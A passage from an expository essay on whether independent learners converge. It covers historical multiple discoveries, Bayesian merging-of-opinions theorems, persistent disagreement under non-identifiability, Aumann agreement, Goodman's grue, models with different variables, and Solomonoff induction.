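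The list is weaker evidence of convergence between frameworks than its length suggests. Darwin and Wallace were both English naturalists who had travelled in the tropics and read Thomas Malthus on population. Adams and Le Verrier applied the same law of gravity to the same records of Uranus. Ogburn and Thomas themselves explained the duplicates by a shared stock of knowledge, and suggested that once people have boats and steam engines, somebody will build a steamboat.

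Chance could also explain much of the pattern in multiple discoveries. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later collected 264 of them, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery, and on average one succeeds, the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution. Discoveries with two discoverers should then be three times as common as those with three, which is close to the observed ratio of 3.5. But in the same model about 37 per cent of possible discoveries have no discoverer, so a long list of multiple discoveries does not show that any particular discovery had to happen.

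People credited with the same discovery did not always find the same thing. Carl Wilhelm Scheele in Sweden isolated oxygen in 1772, two years before Priestley, and both explained it by phlogiston. If Lavoisier counts as a third discoverer, three people found the same gas but explained it with two incompatible theories. In a 1959 essay, Kuhn examined twelve people who contributed to the principle of the conservation of energy between about 1830 and 1850. He found that they had started from different problems, such as engines, animal heat and the philosophy of nature, and had rarely said the same thing. Historians could see a single discovery only because they knew how these contributions were later combined.

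Better evidence comes from peoples who had no contact with each other. Babylonian and Maya astronomers both recorded the appearances of Venus, and both found that five of its cycles take almost exactly eight years. The Maya used 584 days for a cycle, so five cycles came to 2,920 days, or eight years of 365 days. The two peoples wrote numbers differently, used different calendars and attached different gods and omens to the planet, and neither needed a correct theory of where Venus was. Two unrelated traditions therefore reached the same prediction. But both had human eyes and an interest in the sky, so the case cannot show that every possible learner would find the eight-year pattern.

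### What follows for the four kinds of conclusion

None of these arguments gives a good reason to expect people to disagree permanently about predictions if they can record the same observables and consider one another's hypotheses. The Venus tables fit this pattern, as do other cases: Kepler could use Tycho's tables, and German chemists could exchange jars of mercury calx. The historical record may make agreement look easier than it is, because historians of science write mostly about disputes that ended. Agreement may also be slow, because the two sides may first have to agree on what a competent measurement is, and that can require trust as well as data.

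Conclusions about hidden causes are less secure. Capable people who accept the same predictions can disagree for decades about what lies behind them, as supporters of Bohm's theory and the Copenhagen view have done. It is also hard to tell whether such a tie is permanent. The tie between Tycho's system and a moving Earth looked unbreakable to anyone who considered only the planets, but it was eventually broken. When scientists agree on causes before the data require it, as most astronomers did about the moving Earth, they do so because they also share standards, such as a preference for one law over many. Learners without those standards might have reached a different conclusion.

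Putnam's counting example shows that concepts can differ in detail without limit, and people can often learn a second set of concepts without giving up the first. Davidson's argument makes it hard to describe two languages that cannot be translated into each other at all, but it does not show that two independent learners would choose the same concepts. The historical cases are not direct evidence on this question, because all the scientists in them were human and most had read the same books.

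The arguments establish least about decisions and values. Chemists could agree that a calx gives off oxygen and still disagree about whether to prefer a simpler theory or a more complete one, and on Kuhn's account both choices are rational. Darius's visitors understood each other's customs well enough to be appalled by them. More observation might have changed what either group believed about the dead, but Popper gives no reason to think it would have changed the duties they felt toward the dead.

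## Theorems for agents who describe the data alike

In the historical cases, people who disagreed about causes could often still record their observations in the same terms. Mathematicians have studied agents who share such terms from the start. In their models, two Bayesian agents see the same sequence of signals, describe every signal the same way and differ only in their priors. Their predictions will merge if neither rules out what the other considers possible, but their views about what produces the signals may differ forever.

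### Savage's claim

The American statistician Leonard Savage claimed in 1954 that a Bayesian will eventually learn the truth if the signals are informative and the Bayesian gave the truth a nonzero prior probability. If so, two Bayesians who watch the same signals must end up agreeing, however far apart they began. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that economists often rely on this kind of argument when they assume that everyone in a model has the same prior.

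Suppose the world is in state A or state B. The signal "a" occurs 70% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B, all other signals are "b", and both agents know this. Each "a" then multiplies an agent's odds on A by 7/3, and each "b" divides them by 7/3. After n signals, of which k are "a",

odds on A = prior odds on A × (7/3)^(2k − n)

Ten signals with seven "a"s multiply the odds of A by about 30. An agent who began with a probability of 0.5 for A reaches 0.97, while one who began at 0.01 reaches only 0.23. After a hundred signals with seventy "a"s, the factor is about 5 × 10¹⁴, and both agents are practically certain of A.

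Besides describing the signals in the same way, these agents consider the same two hypotheses and agree on how often each state would produce an "a", so they can disagree only about how likely A was at the outset.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result, in which the agents need not agree about how the signals arise. Each agent has a probability distribution over all the infinite sequences of signals that might occur. Call these distributions P and Q. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if P considers possible everything that Q considers possible. In symbols, for every event E,

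if P(E) = 0, then Q(E) = 0

An event here can be a fact about the whole sequence, such as "in the long run, 60% of the signals are 'a'".

After n signals x₁, …, xₙ, the two agents can compare the probabilities they give to everything that might happen next. Let dₙ be the largest difference over all future events:

dₙ = sup |P(E | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(E | x₁, …, xₙ)|

Blackwell and Dubins proved that if Q ≪ P, then dₙ shrinks to zero with probability 1 under Q. If P ≪ Q as well, both agents should be certain that dₙ will shrink to zero. Statisticians call this the merging of opinions, and it concerns only predictions of future signals.

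QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, illustrates the theorem with a coin. A sceptic starts by giving heads a probability of 1/9, and an optimist gives it 8/9. After n tosses with k heads, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are (1 + k)/(n + 9) and (8 + k)/(n + 9). The gap is 7/(n + 9), which falls from 0.78 before any tosses to 0.06 after a hundred and about 0.01 after six hundred. Agreement about the entire future comes more slowly, and the theorem puts no limit on how long it takes. In a simulated run with a coin that favoured heads, dₙ was still 0.23 after six hundred tosses.

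The usual proof follows the ratio of the probabilities that the agents gave to the signals so far:

Zₙ = Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ)

If Q ≪ P, then Q gives probability 1 to this ratio converging to a positive, finite number. Once the ratio has nearly converged, further signals can hardly change it, so the two agents must give those signals almost the same probability. With the sceptic as Q and the optimist as P, the ratio converges to ((1 − p)/p)⁷, where p is the long-run share of heads. If p is 0.65, this is about 1/76. From then on, the sceptic's probability for the whole sequence stays about 76 times lower than the optimist's, but the two agents give almost the same probabilities to future tosses.

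Without absolute continuity, the ratio need not settle. Suppose one agent is certain that the chance of heads is 0.30 and the other is certain that it is 0.75. Neither learns from the tosses, so their predictions for the next one stay 0.45 apart. Both consider every finite run of heads and tails possible, so no observation proves either of them wrong. In an infinite sequence, however, each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that the other considers certain.

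The condition may also hold in one direction only. Suppose one agent thinks the chance of heads lies between 0 and ½, another thinks it lies between 0 and 1, and each considers all values in its range equally likely. The agent with the narrower range is certain that their opinions will merge, while the other gives this a probability of only ½. If the coin lands heads 75% of the time, no number of tosses can move the first agent's estimate above ½, and dₙ approaches 1.

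### How demanding the condition is

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, prove the theorem differently, through bets. If one agent gives an event probability p and another gives it a lower probability q, they can agree on a bet in which the first agent receives (2 − p − q)/(p − q) dollars from the second if the event happens and pays the second (p + q)/(p − q) dollars if it does not. Each expects to win one dollar. For the agents who are certain that the chance of heads is 0.75 and 0.30 respectively, the first receives $2.11 on heads and pays $2.33 on tails.

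If such disagreements never stop, and the gap between p and q never falls below some fixed size, the agents can keep betting forever. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of winning an average of a dollar per bet. One agent is therefore certain of an outcome the other considers impossible, which contradicts absolute continuity.

Miller and Sanchirico think this proof makes the theorem less impressive, because assuming absolute continuity amounts to assuming that the agents will converge. With a short list of hypotheses, the condition looks like ordinary open-mindedness, since agents only have to give each hypothesis some probability. But there are too many infinite sequences for anyone to give each a positive probability. An agent who gives all sequences of the same length equal probability may seem open-minded but is certain that the coin is fair, and will still predict heads with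 probability ½ after a thousand heads in a row. Agents could satisfy the condition by choosing their hypotheses from the same list, but Miller and Sanchirico object that agents who agree on the list have already done most of the learning.

The same two economists proved a stronger result in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997). If two agents' priors are chosen at random, under a broad definition of "random", the probability that the agents will come to agree even about the next signal is zero. This shows that Bayes' rule alone gives no reason to expect convergence, and that agents' priors must already share a good deal of structure for them to converge. It doesn't estimate how often real people fail to converge, because they don't get their priors at random.

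For their predictions about the near future to merge, agents need a weaker condition than absolute continuity. In *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996), Lehrer and Smorodinsky found many cases in which short-term predictions nearly merge without it. For example, someone who spreads their belief smoothly over every possible chance of the coin landing heads gives probability zero to that chance being exactly 0.65. If 0.65 is the true value, QuantEcon explains, this person's forecasts of the whole infinite future never merge with the truth, but their forecasts of the next toss still approach 0.65. The sceptic and the optimist need to share the assumption that the tosses are independent and have a fixed, unknown chance of heads. That assumption is part of a conceptual framework, and someone who expected the coin to follow a hidden pattern might not converge with either of them.

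### An instrument that may be inverted

Agents who make identical predictions can still disagree about theory. Suppose both agents give the earlier states A and B a prior of 0.5 each. An instrument gives the signal "a" 70% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B. If the instrument is inverted, these figures are reversed. Agent 1 gives inversion a probability of 0.1, and Agent 2 gives it 0.8.

Suppose "a" occurs 70% of the time in the long run. Then either the state is A and the instrument works normally, or the state is B and the instrument is inverted. Agent 1 gave these explanations prior probabilities of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and so now gives A a probability of 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. Agent 2 gave them prior probabilities of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and so now gives A a probability of 0.10/0.50 = 0.2.

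| Signals so far | Probability both agents give to "a" next | Agent 1's probability for A | Agent 2's probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One "a" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Seven "a"s in ten | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 70% "a" in the long run | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The agents make identical predictions at every stage. Before any signals arrive, each gives a probability of 0.5 to a long-run frequency of 70% and 0.5 to a frequency of 30%, so both give any particular sequence the same probability. Absolute continuity holds, and dₙ is zero from the start. But their probabilities for the state start out equal and end 0.7 apart, because they interpret the shared signals using different beliefs about the instrument. Each agent's probability of inversion ends where it began, because the signals alone carry no information about it.

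Unlike Ann and Ben, who fixed the commentator's reliability in advance, Agents 1 and 2 treat inversion as an unknown. This does not help them when every signal depends on the state and the instrument together, which is a case of strict non-identifiability.

People often care more about the state than about the signals. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, give the example of the dispute over weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, where people wanted to know whether the weapons existed, not how often the news would mention them. They also show that lasting disagreement about the state requires doubt about which way the evidence points. If both agents are certain that each signal is right more often than wrong, they will eventually agree about the state, even if they differ about how often it is right.

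### Slight doubts about what signals mean

Agents 1 and 2 disagree strongly about the instrument, but Acemoglu and colleagues proved in 2016 that even slight doubts can cause large disagreements. In any model where agents know exactly how often each signal occurs in each state, one can add an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty about those frequencies that makes both agents almost certain they will disagree substantially for ever.

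The reason lies in how agents interpret a frequency they did not expect. Let ρ be the long-run frequency of "a". An agent's density f_A(ρ) measures how much probability the agent places near ρ if the state is A, and f_B(ρ) does the same for B. After an endless run of signals both agents know ρ, and each gives A the probability

P(A | ρ) = 1 / (1 + [P(B) / P(A)] × [f_B(ρ) / f_A(ρ)])

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. An agent may have considered the observed frequency extremely unlikely in either state, but its effect on the agent's beliefs depends on how much less likely it was in one state than in the other.

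For example, suppose Agent 1 is 99% sure that the signal matches the state between 69.5% and 70.5% of the time, while Agent 2 is 99% sure that the range is 71.5% to 72.5%. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all frequencies. If the frequency of "a" settles at 70%, Agent 1's likelihood ratio is about 1/9,900, and Agent 1 becomes practically certain of A. For Agent 2, a frequency of 70% is equally unlikely in both states, so the ratio is 1. Agent 2 concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to the prior. If the priors for A were 1/3 for Agent 1 and 2/3 for Agent 2, their final probabilities of A differ by about 1/3. Had the frequency settled at 72%, Agent 2 would have learned the state and Agent 1 would not. Each agent can therefore be almost certain of learning the truth and that the other will fail to. Narrower bands that lie closer together lead to the same result.

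Discarding evidence because it is slightly too weak or too strong resembles something people do. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president deciding on a promotion. A department chair tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in the journal would impress her, and five would impress her more. If the candidate had 2,000 papers there, she would begin to doubt the chair's claim.

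Whether slight doubts have this effect depends on how quickly the tails of the densities fall as the frequency moves away from what the agent expected. Suppose the state is A, Agent 1 expects signals to match the state 60% of the time, and Agent 2 expects 80%. The frequency of "a" settles at 60%. Agent 2 expected 80% in A and 20% in B, so the observed frequency is 20 percentage points from the expectation for A and 40 from the expectation for B.

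- With polynomial tails, the density falls as a power of the distance. If it falls with the square, Agent 2's likelihood ratio is (0.2/0.4)² = 1/4. From even priors, Agent 2 gives A a probability of 0.8, while Agent 1 is nearly certain of it. Making Agent 2 more confident lowers both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 1/4 and the gap of 0.2 never closes.
- With exponential tails, the density falls as e^(−m × distance), where a larger m means more confidence. The ratio is e^(−0.2m), which is 0.14 when m is 10 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when m is 100. As Agent 2's confidence grows, even a surprising frequency becomes overwhelming evidence for A, and the agents agree.

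The normal distribution has tails that fall at least this fast, but the t-distribution, which statisticians use in place of the normal when they do not know its variance, has polynomial tails. Agents who are unsure how accurate their own expectations are may therefore be the ones who never agree. The size of the disagreement also depends on how far apart their expectations are. If the agents had expected 69% and 71%, the same calculation would leave them only about 0.0025 apart. Slight doubts therefore produce a large and permanent disagreement only if the agents' expectations clearly differ or their densities have sharp edges, like the bands in the earlier example.

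Such agents may agree closely for a long time before their beliefs diverge. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, when uncertainty about the signals is small enough, there is a middle period in which the agents' beliefs are as close as one likes for as long as one likes. A few signals give only a rough idea of the frequency, which both agents interpret in much the same way. Later they know the frequency precisely enough for their small differences to matter. In one calculation, with priors of 2/3 and 1/3 and uncertainty of only about one part in a thousand, the expected disagreement first fell and then, after about thirty signals, began to grow rapidly towards 5/9. Agreement between two such agents about a hidden state after a moderate amount of data is therefore weak evidence that they will continue to agree.

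Expecting to disagree in the future can also affect what people do today. Suppose an asset will pay $1 in state A and nothing in state B. Its owner gives A a probability of 1/3, and a buyer who can set the price gives it 2/3. The buyer expects to gain 1/3 of a dollar by paying 1/3 of a dollar now. But the buyer also expects to learn the state soon, while the owner goes on believing 1/3. A buyer who waits has a 2/3 chance of paying 1/3 of a dollar for an asset certain to pay $1, an expected gain of 4/9 of a dollar. The buyer therefore waits, whereas buyers who expected the signals to bring agreement would trade at once.

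### When the world has more dimensions than the signals

The inverted instrument is a simple example of a common problem, in which one signal depends on several hidden quantities. Loh and Phelan (2019), in *Dimensionality and Disagreement*, describe a liberal and a conservative who watch the news under a conservative government. Reports of national decline could mean that the country is weak and the media are truthful, or that the country is strong and the media are biased. The liberal concludes that the government is failing, while the conservative concludes that the media are biased.

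Loh and Phelan add a realistic limitation. Tracking every combination of hidden quantities is hard, so their agents hold a separate belief about each quantity and multiply these beliefs when they need a combination. The liberal compares "weak and truthful" with "strong and truthful" and with "weak and biased", finds that both alternatives explain the reports badly, and becomes more confident in the first. The conservative does the same from the opposite starting point. Neither gives proper weight to changing both beliefs at once.

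This shortcut makes disagreement much worse, as the inverted instrument example shows. Suppose one agent gives A and a normal instrument a probability of 0.6 each, another gives them 0.4 each, and "a" again occurs 70% of the time. Agents who tracked all four combinations would end up giving A probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. If they keep separate beliefs about A and the instrument, and treat them as independent after every signal, the first "a" moves them from 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.64 and 0.36. They keep moving apart until one is certain of A and a normal instrument and the other is certain of B and an inverted one. They would reach the same two certainties if they started at 0.51 and 0.49.

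In Loh and Phelan's model, beliefs converge to the truth when such ambiguous signals are rare. When they are frequent, beliefs diverge, and more information strengthens the disagreement. Unlike agents who leave out a variable, these agents have all the variables they need and err only in how they combine them. The model shows that evidence can make two agents' beliefs diverge even if neither agent ignores or distorts it. Experiments on polarization can test whether people reason this way.

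### Aumann's agreement theorem

A different theorem seems to leave much less room for disagreement. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The two people may have seen different data, unlike Blackwell and Dubins's agents, who see the same data but start with different priors.

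A conversation about a die shows how the theorem works. Carla and Dev want to know whether a fair four-sided die has landed on 1 or 4. It has landed on 1. Carla learns only that the number is 1 or 2, rather than 3 or 4, and Dev learns only that it is not 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has.

Carla announces a probability of 1/2. She would have said the same if the number were 3 or 4, so Dev learns nothing from this and announces 1/3. Carla learns from his answer that the number is not 4. If she had been told "3 or 4", she would now know that it was 3 and would announce 0, so when she repeats 1/2, Dev can infer that the number is 1 or 2, and he moves to 1/2 as well. Neither has directly told the other what they saw, but because they share a prior, each can treat the other's probability as evidence.

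Common priors are not quite enough to guarantee agreement. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), the philosopher Harvey Lederman identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that each updates it by Bayes' rule.

The common prior is the larger difficulty for agents with different conceptual frameworks. Agents who share a prior already agree on what the possibilities are and how each relates to the evidence, which is most of what the original question is about. Agents 1 and 2 have no private information to exchange, but they started with different beliefs about the instrument. They can therefore announce 0.9 and 0.2 to each other forever, and understand exactly why they differ, without contradicting Aumann's theorem. We also can't assume that long experience will have given them a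 common prior, because the instrument example shows how shared experience can leave such a difference in place.

### What would end the disagreement

More readings from the same instrument will not resolve the disagreement between Agents 1 and 2. Switching the object to its other state will not resolve it either, unless they already know which state that is. The frequency of "a" will fall from 70% to 30% whether the object started in A and the instrument is normal, or it started in B and the instrument is inverted. Acemoglu and colleagues note that letting agents choose what to observe does not remove this kind of disagreement unless it allows them to identify the state.

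A second instrument of the same make could increase the disagreement. Suppose each agent thinks the second instrument is as likely to be inverted as the first, and that whether one is inverted is independent of the other. If the second also gives "a" 70% of the time, Agent 1's probability for A rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and Agent 2's falls from 0.2 to 0.06. If it gives "a" only 30% of the time, exactly one of the instruments must be inverted, so both agents return to 0.5 and agree without knowing the state.

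The agents need data that bear on the instrument alone or the state alone. The simplest test is to point the original instrument at an object that both agree is in state A. If seven of ten readings are "a", the odds that the instrument is normal rise by a factor of about 30. Agent 1's probability that it is normal rises from 0.9 to 0.996, and Agent 2's from 0.2 to 0.88. Because "a" occurred 70% of the time with the original object, these are also their new probabilities that the original object is in state A. After twenty test readings with fourteen "a"s, both probabilities are above 0.99. The agents could also inspect the original object directly or measure it with an instrument they both trust.

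Each of these remedies relies on something the agents already agree about. If they also dispute whether the test object is in state A, they must find another object or test. The chemist Hermbstädt found such common ground by testing his opponents' own mercury calx.

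## Theorems for agents with different variables or languages

The agents in the previous theorems all used the same name for each signal. Agents who sort their observations differently can apply the same rule to the same data and make opposite predictions. For long-run predictions, though, differences in language matter less than differences in which variables or hypotheses the agents leave out.

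### Grue

Nelson Goodman published the best-known example in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. An ordinary rule of induction is to expect the next emerald to have any property shared by all the emeralds already examined. An English speaker who follows this rule expects the first new emerald examined in 2050 to be green, but someone who thinks in terms of grue expects it to be grue, which means blue for an emerald nobody examined before 2050.

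Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" makes the word seem artificial only to people who start with "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise, and would think that English had the artificial words.

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none, so he thought they should go on predicting with "green". This assumes a shared history of language. A community that had always predicted with "grue" would have been right just as often so far, and by Goodman's standard it should go on predicting with "grue".

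Other philosophers have argued that green is a more natural property than grue. Quine suggested in 1969 that evolution gave us our sense of which things are alike, because animals that generalized badly tended to die young. David Lewis held in 1983 that some properties mark real similarities in the world, regardless of what anyone thinks. Even if Lewis is right, a learner would still need some way to find those properties. Evolution can't supply one that picks green over grue, since an animal that sorted berries by grue would have eaten the same ones up to now as an animal that sorted them by green.

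A third proposal is that "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, tests this idea on strings of digits. In the programming language Python, two short lines print zeros forever, but printing ten zeros and then only ones takes a counter and a second loop. In a language that had "ten zeros, then ones" as a basic command, the second string would be simpler. Anyone who appeals to simplicity therefore needs a separate reason to measure it in one language rather than another.

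The effect of milder differences in categories can fade with experience. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) considers two people who watch ravens. One records only "black" or "not black", and the other records "black", "white" or "coloured". If each treats all possible proportions as equally likely, their probabilities that the first raven will be black are 1/2 and 1/3. After n black ravens, their probabilities that the next will be black are (n + 1)/(n + 2) and (n + 1)/(n + 3). The gap is 0.07 after ten ravens and 0.001 after a thousand. Grue is harder because no emerald examined before 2050 can favour "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue", or the reverse.

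### Agents who keep different variables

The raven watchers both record whether a bird is black, which is all they need to predict blackness. Mailath and Samuelson (2020), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, study agents whose models each leave out something that matters to the prediction. For example, one analyst might predict a share price from the company's sales and debts, and another from charts of past prices. Each agent knows exactly how often the predicted event occurs for every combination of the variables in their own model, as if from an unlimited record of past cases. The agents repeatedly tell each other their probabilities and update.

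Adding a second agent to the simplest of Mailath and Samuelson's examples shows what can go wrong. Suppose a seed sprouts if and only if it is both warm and wet. A warm, dry seed is written (1,0), a warm, wet one (1,1), and so on, and all four states are equally common. Eva considers only whether a seed is warm. No cold seeds sprout and half of the warm ones do, so she gives a warm seed a probability of 1/2 of sprouting. Femi considers only whether a seed is wet, and by the same reasoning gives a wet seed a probability of 1/2.

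| State (warm, wet) | Correct probability | Eva | Femi |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At (1,0), Eva can infer from Femi's 0 that the seed is dry. But in her model water could matter only as evidence about warmth, and it provides none, so she stays at 1/2. At (1,1), they agree from the start and have nothing more to say, although their combined observations make it certain that the seed will sprout.

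Eva will never find an error in her own records, because half of her warm seeds sprout, as she expects. She could discover that her model is wrong by noticing that no seed ever sprouts when Femi announces 0. Mailath and Samuelson exclude this by assuming that agents never question their models. They defend the assumption by arguing that real data are finite and the list of possible variables is endless, so people can always blame a surprise on something they did not observe. They also cite work by Giacomini, Skreta and Turén on 75 professional forecasters of US inflation between 2007 and 2014, who mostly kept to their own models even though they disagreed. Even so, Eva and Femi's lasting disagreement depends on stubbornness as well as on missing variables.

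Mailath and Samuelson proved that cases like (1,1) are common. Suppose that every state is possible, that the agents' models do not overlap, and that the models together contain just the variables needed to settle the question, but no single model contains them all. Then there is a state in which all the agents are unsure. Since the correct probability given the full data is always 0 or 1, it lies outside the range of the agents' beliefs in that state, and no average or median of those beliefs can recover it. In another of their examples, the correct probability lies outside that range in every state. The agents' probabilities are always 1/2 or 9/16, while the correct ones are 7/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 7/8.

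Giving one agent more information can make another agent's beliefs worse. In one example, a listener can at first infer the value of a variable it needs from a speaker's probability. Once the speaker also learns a second variable, the listener can infer only the second variable from that probability. The number of states in which the listener is exactly right falls from four out of eight to none.

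Such agents can never disagree so much that one is certain an event will happen while another is certain it won't. Their final beliefs become arbitrarily close if their models keep growing and every variable that eventually enters one model eventually enters the others. This holds even if the agents have seen different information and each still uses variables that the others think absurd, such as signs of the zodiac. Agents with no variables in common will nearly agree if their models' predictions are almost perfectly correlated. They then have practically the same model in different languages, like the players of the number game and of noughts and crosses.

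In a large group, the average belief can come close to the truth if enough members have rich models and their announcements reveal enough of what they know. This happens because these members outnumber those with poor models, who remain unpersuaded.

Agents can also describe the same variable at different levels of detail. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Explainable Belief Harmonization under Dynamic Epistemic Partitions*, imagine sensors observing a surface that can be in one of six conditions. A laser sensor can tell the sixth from all the others, but a camera cannot tell the fourth, fifth and sixth apart. In their framework, an agent must give equal probabilities to conditions it cannot distinguish. Even if the laser sensor's data make the sixth condition certain, the camera can give it a probability of at most 1/3.

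Kostka and Chudziak conclude that agents with different partitions cannot represent the same posterior, so their disagreement is structural rather than irrational. This is too strong as a general claim. Both sensors can assign probability 1 to the condition being one of the last three. The laser sensor could also match the camera's probabilities by discarding detail, though the camera could not match the laser sensor's.

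### Which agent is most confident

When agents with different variables disagree, it may seem sensible to trust whoever is most confident. Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues (2017), in *Competing Models*, show that the most confident agent on a small dataset is often one whose model leaves out something important. All their agents see identical data and try to predict a quantity y from some of the available variables. Before any data arrive, all expect to do equally well. Afterwards each agent works out how large a squared error to expect from their own predictions:

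expected squared error = estimated noise + uncertainty about the coefficients

The second term is smaller for agents with fewer coefficients to estimate. For example, Dr. A thinks only one variable matters, while Dr. B correctly uses a hundred. After five observations, Dr. A is more confident because she has a good estimate of her one coefficient, while Dr. B has learned little about his hundred. As data accumulate, Dr. B's uncertainty shrinks, and Dr. A finds that her model fits badly and has to attribute the errors to noise.

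Suppose the variables are independent, each has variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.1, and the true noise has variance 1. With unlimited data, Dr. B expects a squared error of 1. Dr. A, who mistakes 99 real influences for noise, expects 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99. Each is certain of their own coefficients, but the mean squared difference between their predictions is still 0.99.

Montiel Olea and colleagues simulated 63 agents, one for every combination of six variables, five of which were relevant. The most confident agent won. With a single observation, the winner always used only one variable. As the sample grew towards 50, agents with larger models began to win, and the agent with the correct model won more and more often. The agent who used all six variables also still won sometimes. In very large samples, an agent whose model omits a relevant variable never wins, but one whose model includes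 an irrelevant variable still can.

This correction works only if agents are willing to revise their estimate of the noise. If they are all sure of its size in advance, for any agent who uses all the variables and any amount of data, some agent who uses fewer variables could be more confident. Dr. A would always stay more confident than Dr. B, because no amount of bad fit could lower her confidence.

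### Learners whose hypotheses exclude the truth

Dr. A ends up certain of a coefficient in a model that is wrong. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk described what happens to such learners in general. If none of a Bayesian's hypotheses is true, then under fairly mild conditions the Bayesian's belief concentrates on whichever hypotheses are closest to the truth. The relevant distance between the true probabilities p(x) and those of a hypothesis h(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

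D(p, h) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/h(x)]

It measures how much worse h predicts the data, on average, than the true probabilities would.

Two agents with different lists of hypotheses can therefore become certain of different falsehoods. Suppose a coin is fair, but one agent thinks the chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.6, and the other thinks it is either 0.4 or 0.9. The first agent's hypotheses have divergences of 0.22 and 0.02 respectively, so that agent becomes certain of 0.6. After a hundred tosses with fifty heads, the data have multiplied the odds of 0.6 over 0.2 by 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million. By the same reasoning, the second agent becomes certain of 0.4. Their predictions for the next toss then stay 0.2 apart, however many more tosses they see.

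If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, a learner may never settle on either. Suppose an agent considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as a coin's probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the coin is fair, the lead of heads over tails wanders without limit in both directions, so the agent keeps swinging from near certainty in one hypothesis to near certainty in the other. A second agent with the same two hypotheses and a different prior would usually be just as sure of the same wrong hypothesis at the same time. Learners can therefore agree because they all lack the true hypothesis, as well as because they have found it.

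### Solomonoff prediction and the invariance theorem

One way to avoid Berk's problem is to leave out as few hypotheses as possible. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a learner that considers every hypothesis a computer could use to make predictions. It gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, meaning those that can be written as shorter computer programs.

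The measure needs a reference language. Mathematicians use a universal Turing machine U, an idealized computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print it:

K_U(x) = min{length of p : U(p) = x}

A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the shortest program that prints them has to contain nearly all the digits.

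Solomonoff's learner gives each computable hypothesis h a prior weight of 2^(−K(h)), so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to state starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The learner updates by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this as combining two old principles, keeping every explanation that fits the data and preferring the simple ones.

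Goodman's problem returns at this point, because a different machine V may make different hypotheses short. But any universal machine can imitate any other. Suppose a program of c bits lets U run programs written for V, and another of at most c bits does the reverse. Anything with a short description in one language then has a description at most c bits longer in the other, so for every string x

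|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This is the invariance theorem. The number c depends on the two languages but not on x, so it does not grow as the data get longer.

The theorem limits how much the choice of language can affect predictions. Let μ be the true process that produces a sequence of bits, and M the learner's weighted average. Since μ is one of the hypotheses in the average, M gives any sequence x at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. Therefore

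ln[μ(x)/M(x)] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The left side is a sum with one term for each bit. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the expected value of each term is at least twice the expected squared difference between the probabilities that μ and M give to the next bit. Adding these up over the whole infinite sequence gives

total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2)/2

Changing the reference language raises K(μ) by at most c bits, so it raises this bound by at most c(ln 2)/2, which is about 35 when c is 100. An error of 35 is equivalent to assigning probability 1/2 to about 140 bits that were certain, or to making about 3,500 predictions that are each off by 0.1, spread over an endless sequence.

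The predictions of two such learners must both approach the true probabilities, and therefore each other. This is the strongest convergence result for agents with different languages, because it assumes only that some computable process, possibly with a random element, produces the data. The agents need not agree on a short list of hypotheses. The result also answers the worry that a grue speaker might move the date in the definition of "grue" later each time a prediction fails. Each confident failure adds to a total error that cannot exceed a fixed limit, so the failures must eventually stop.

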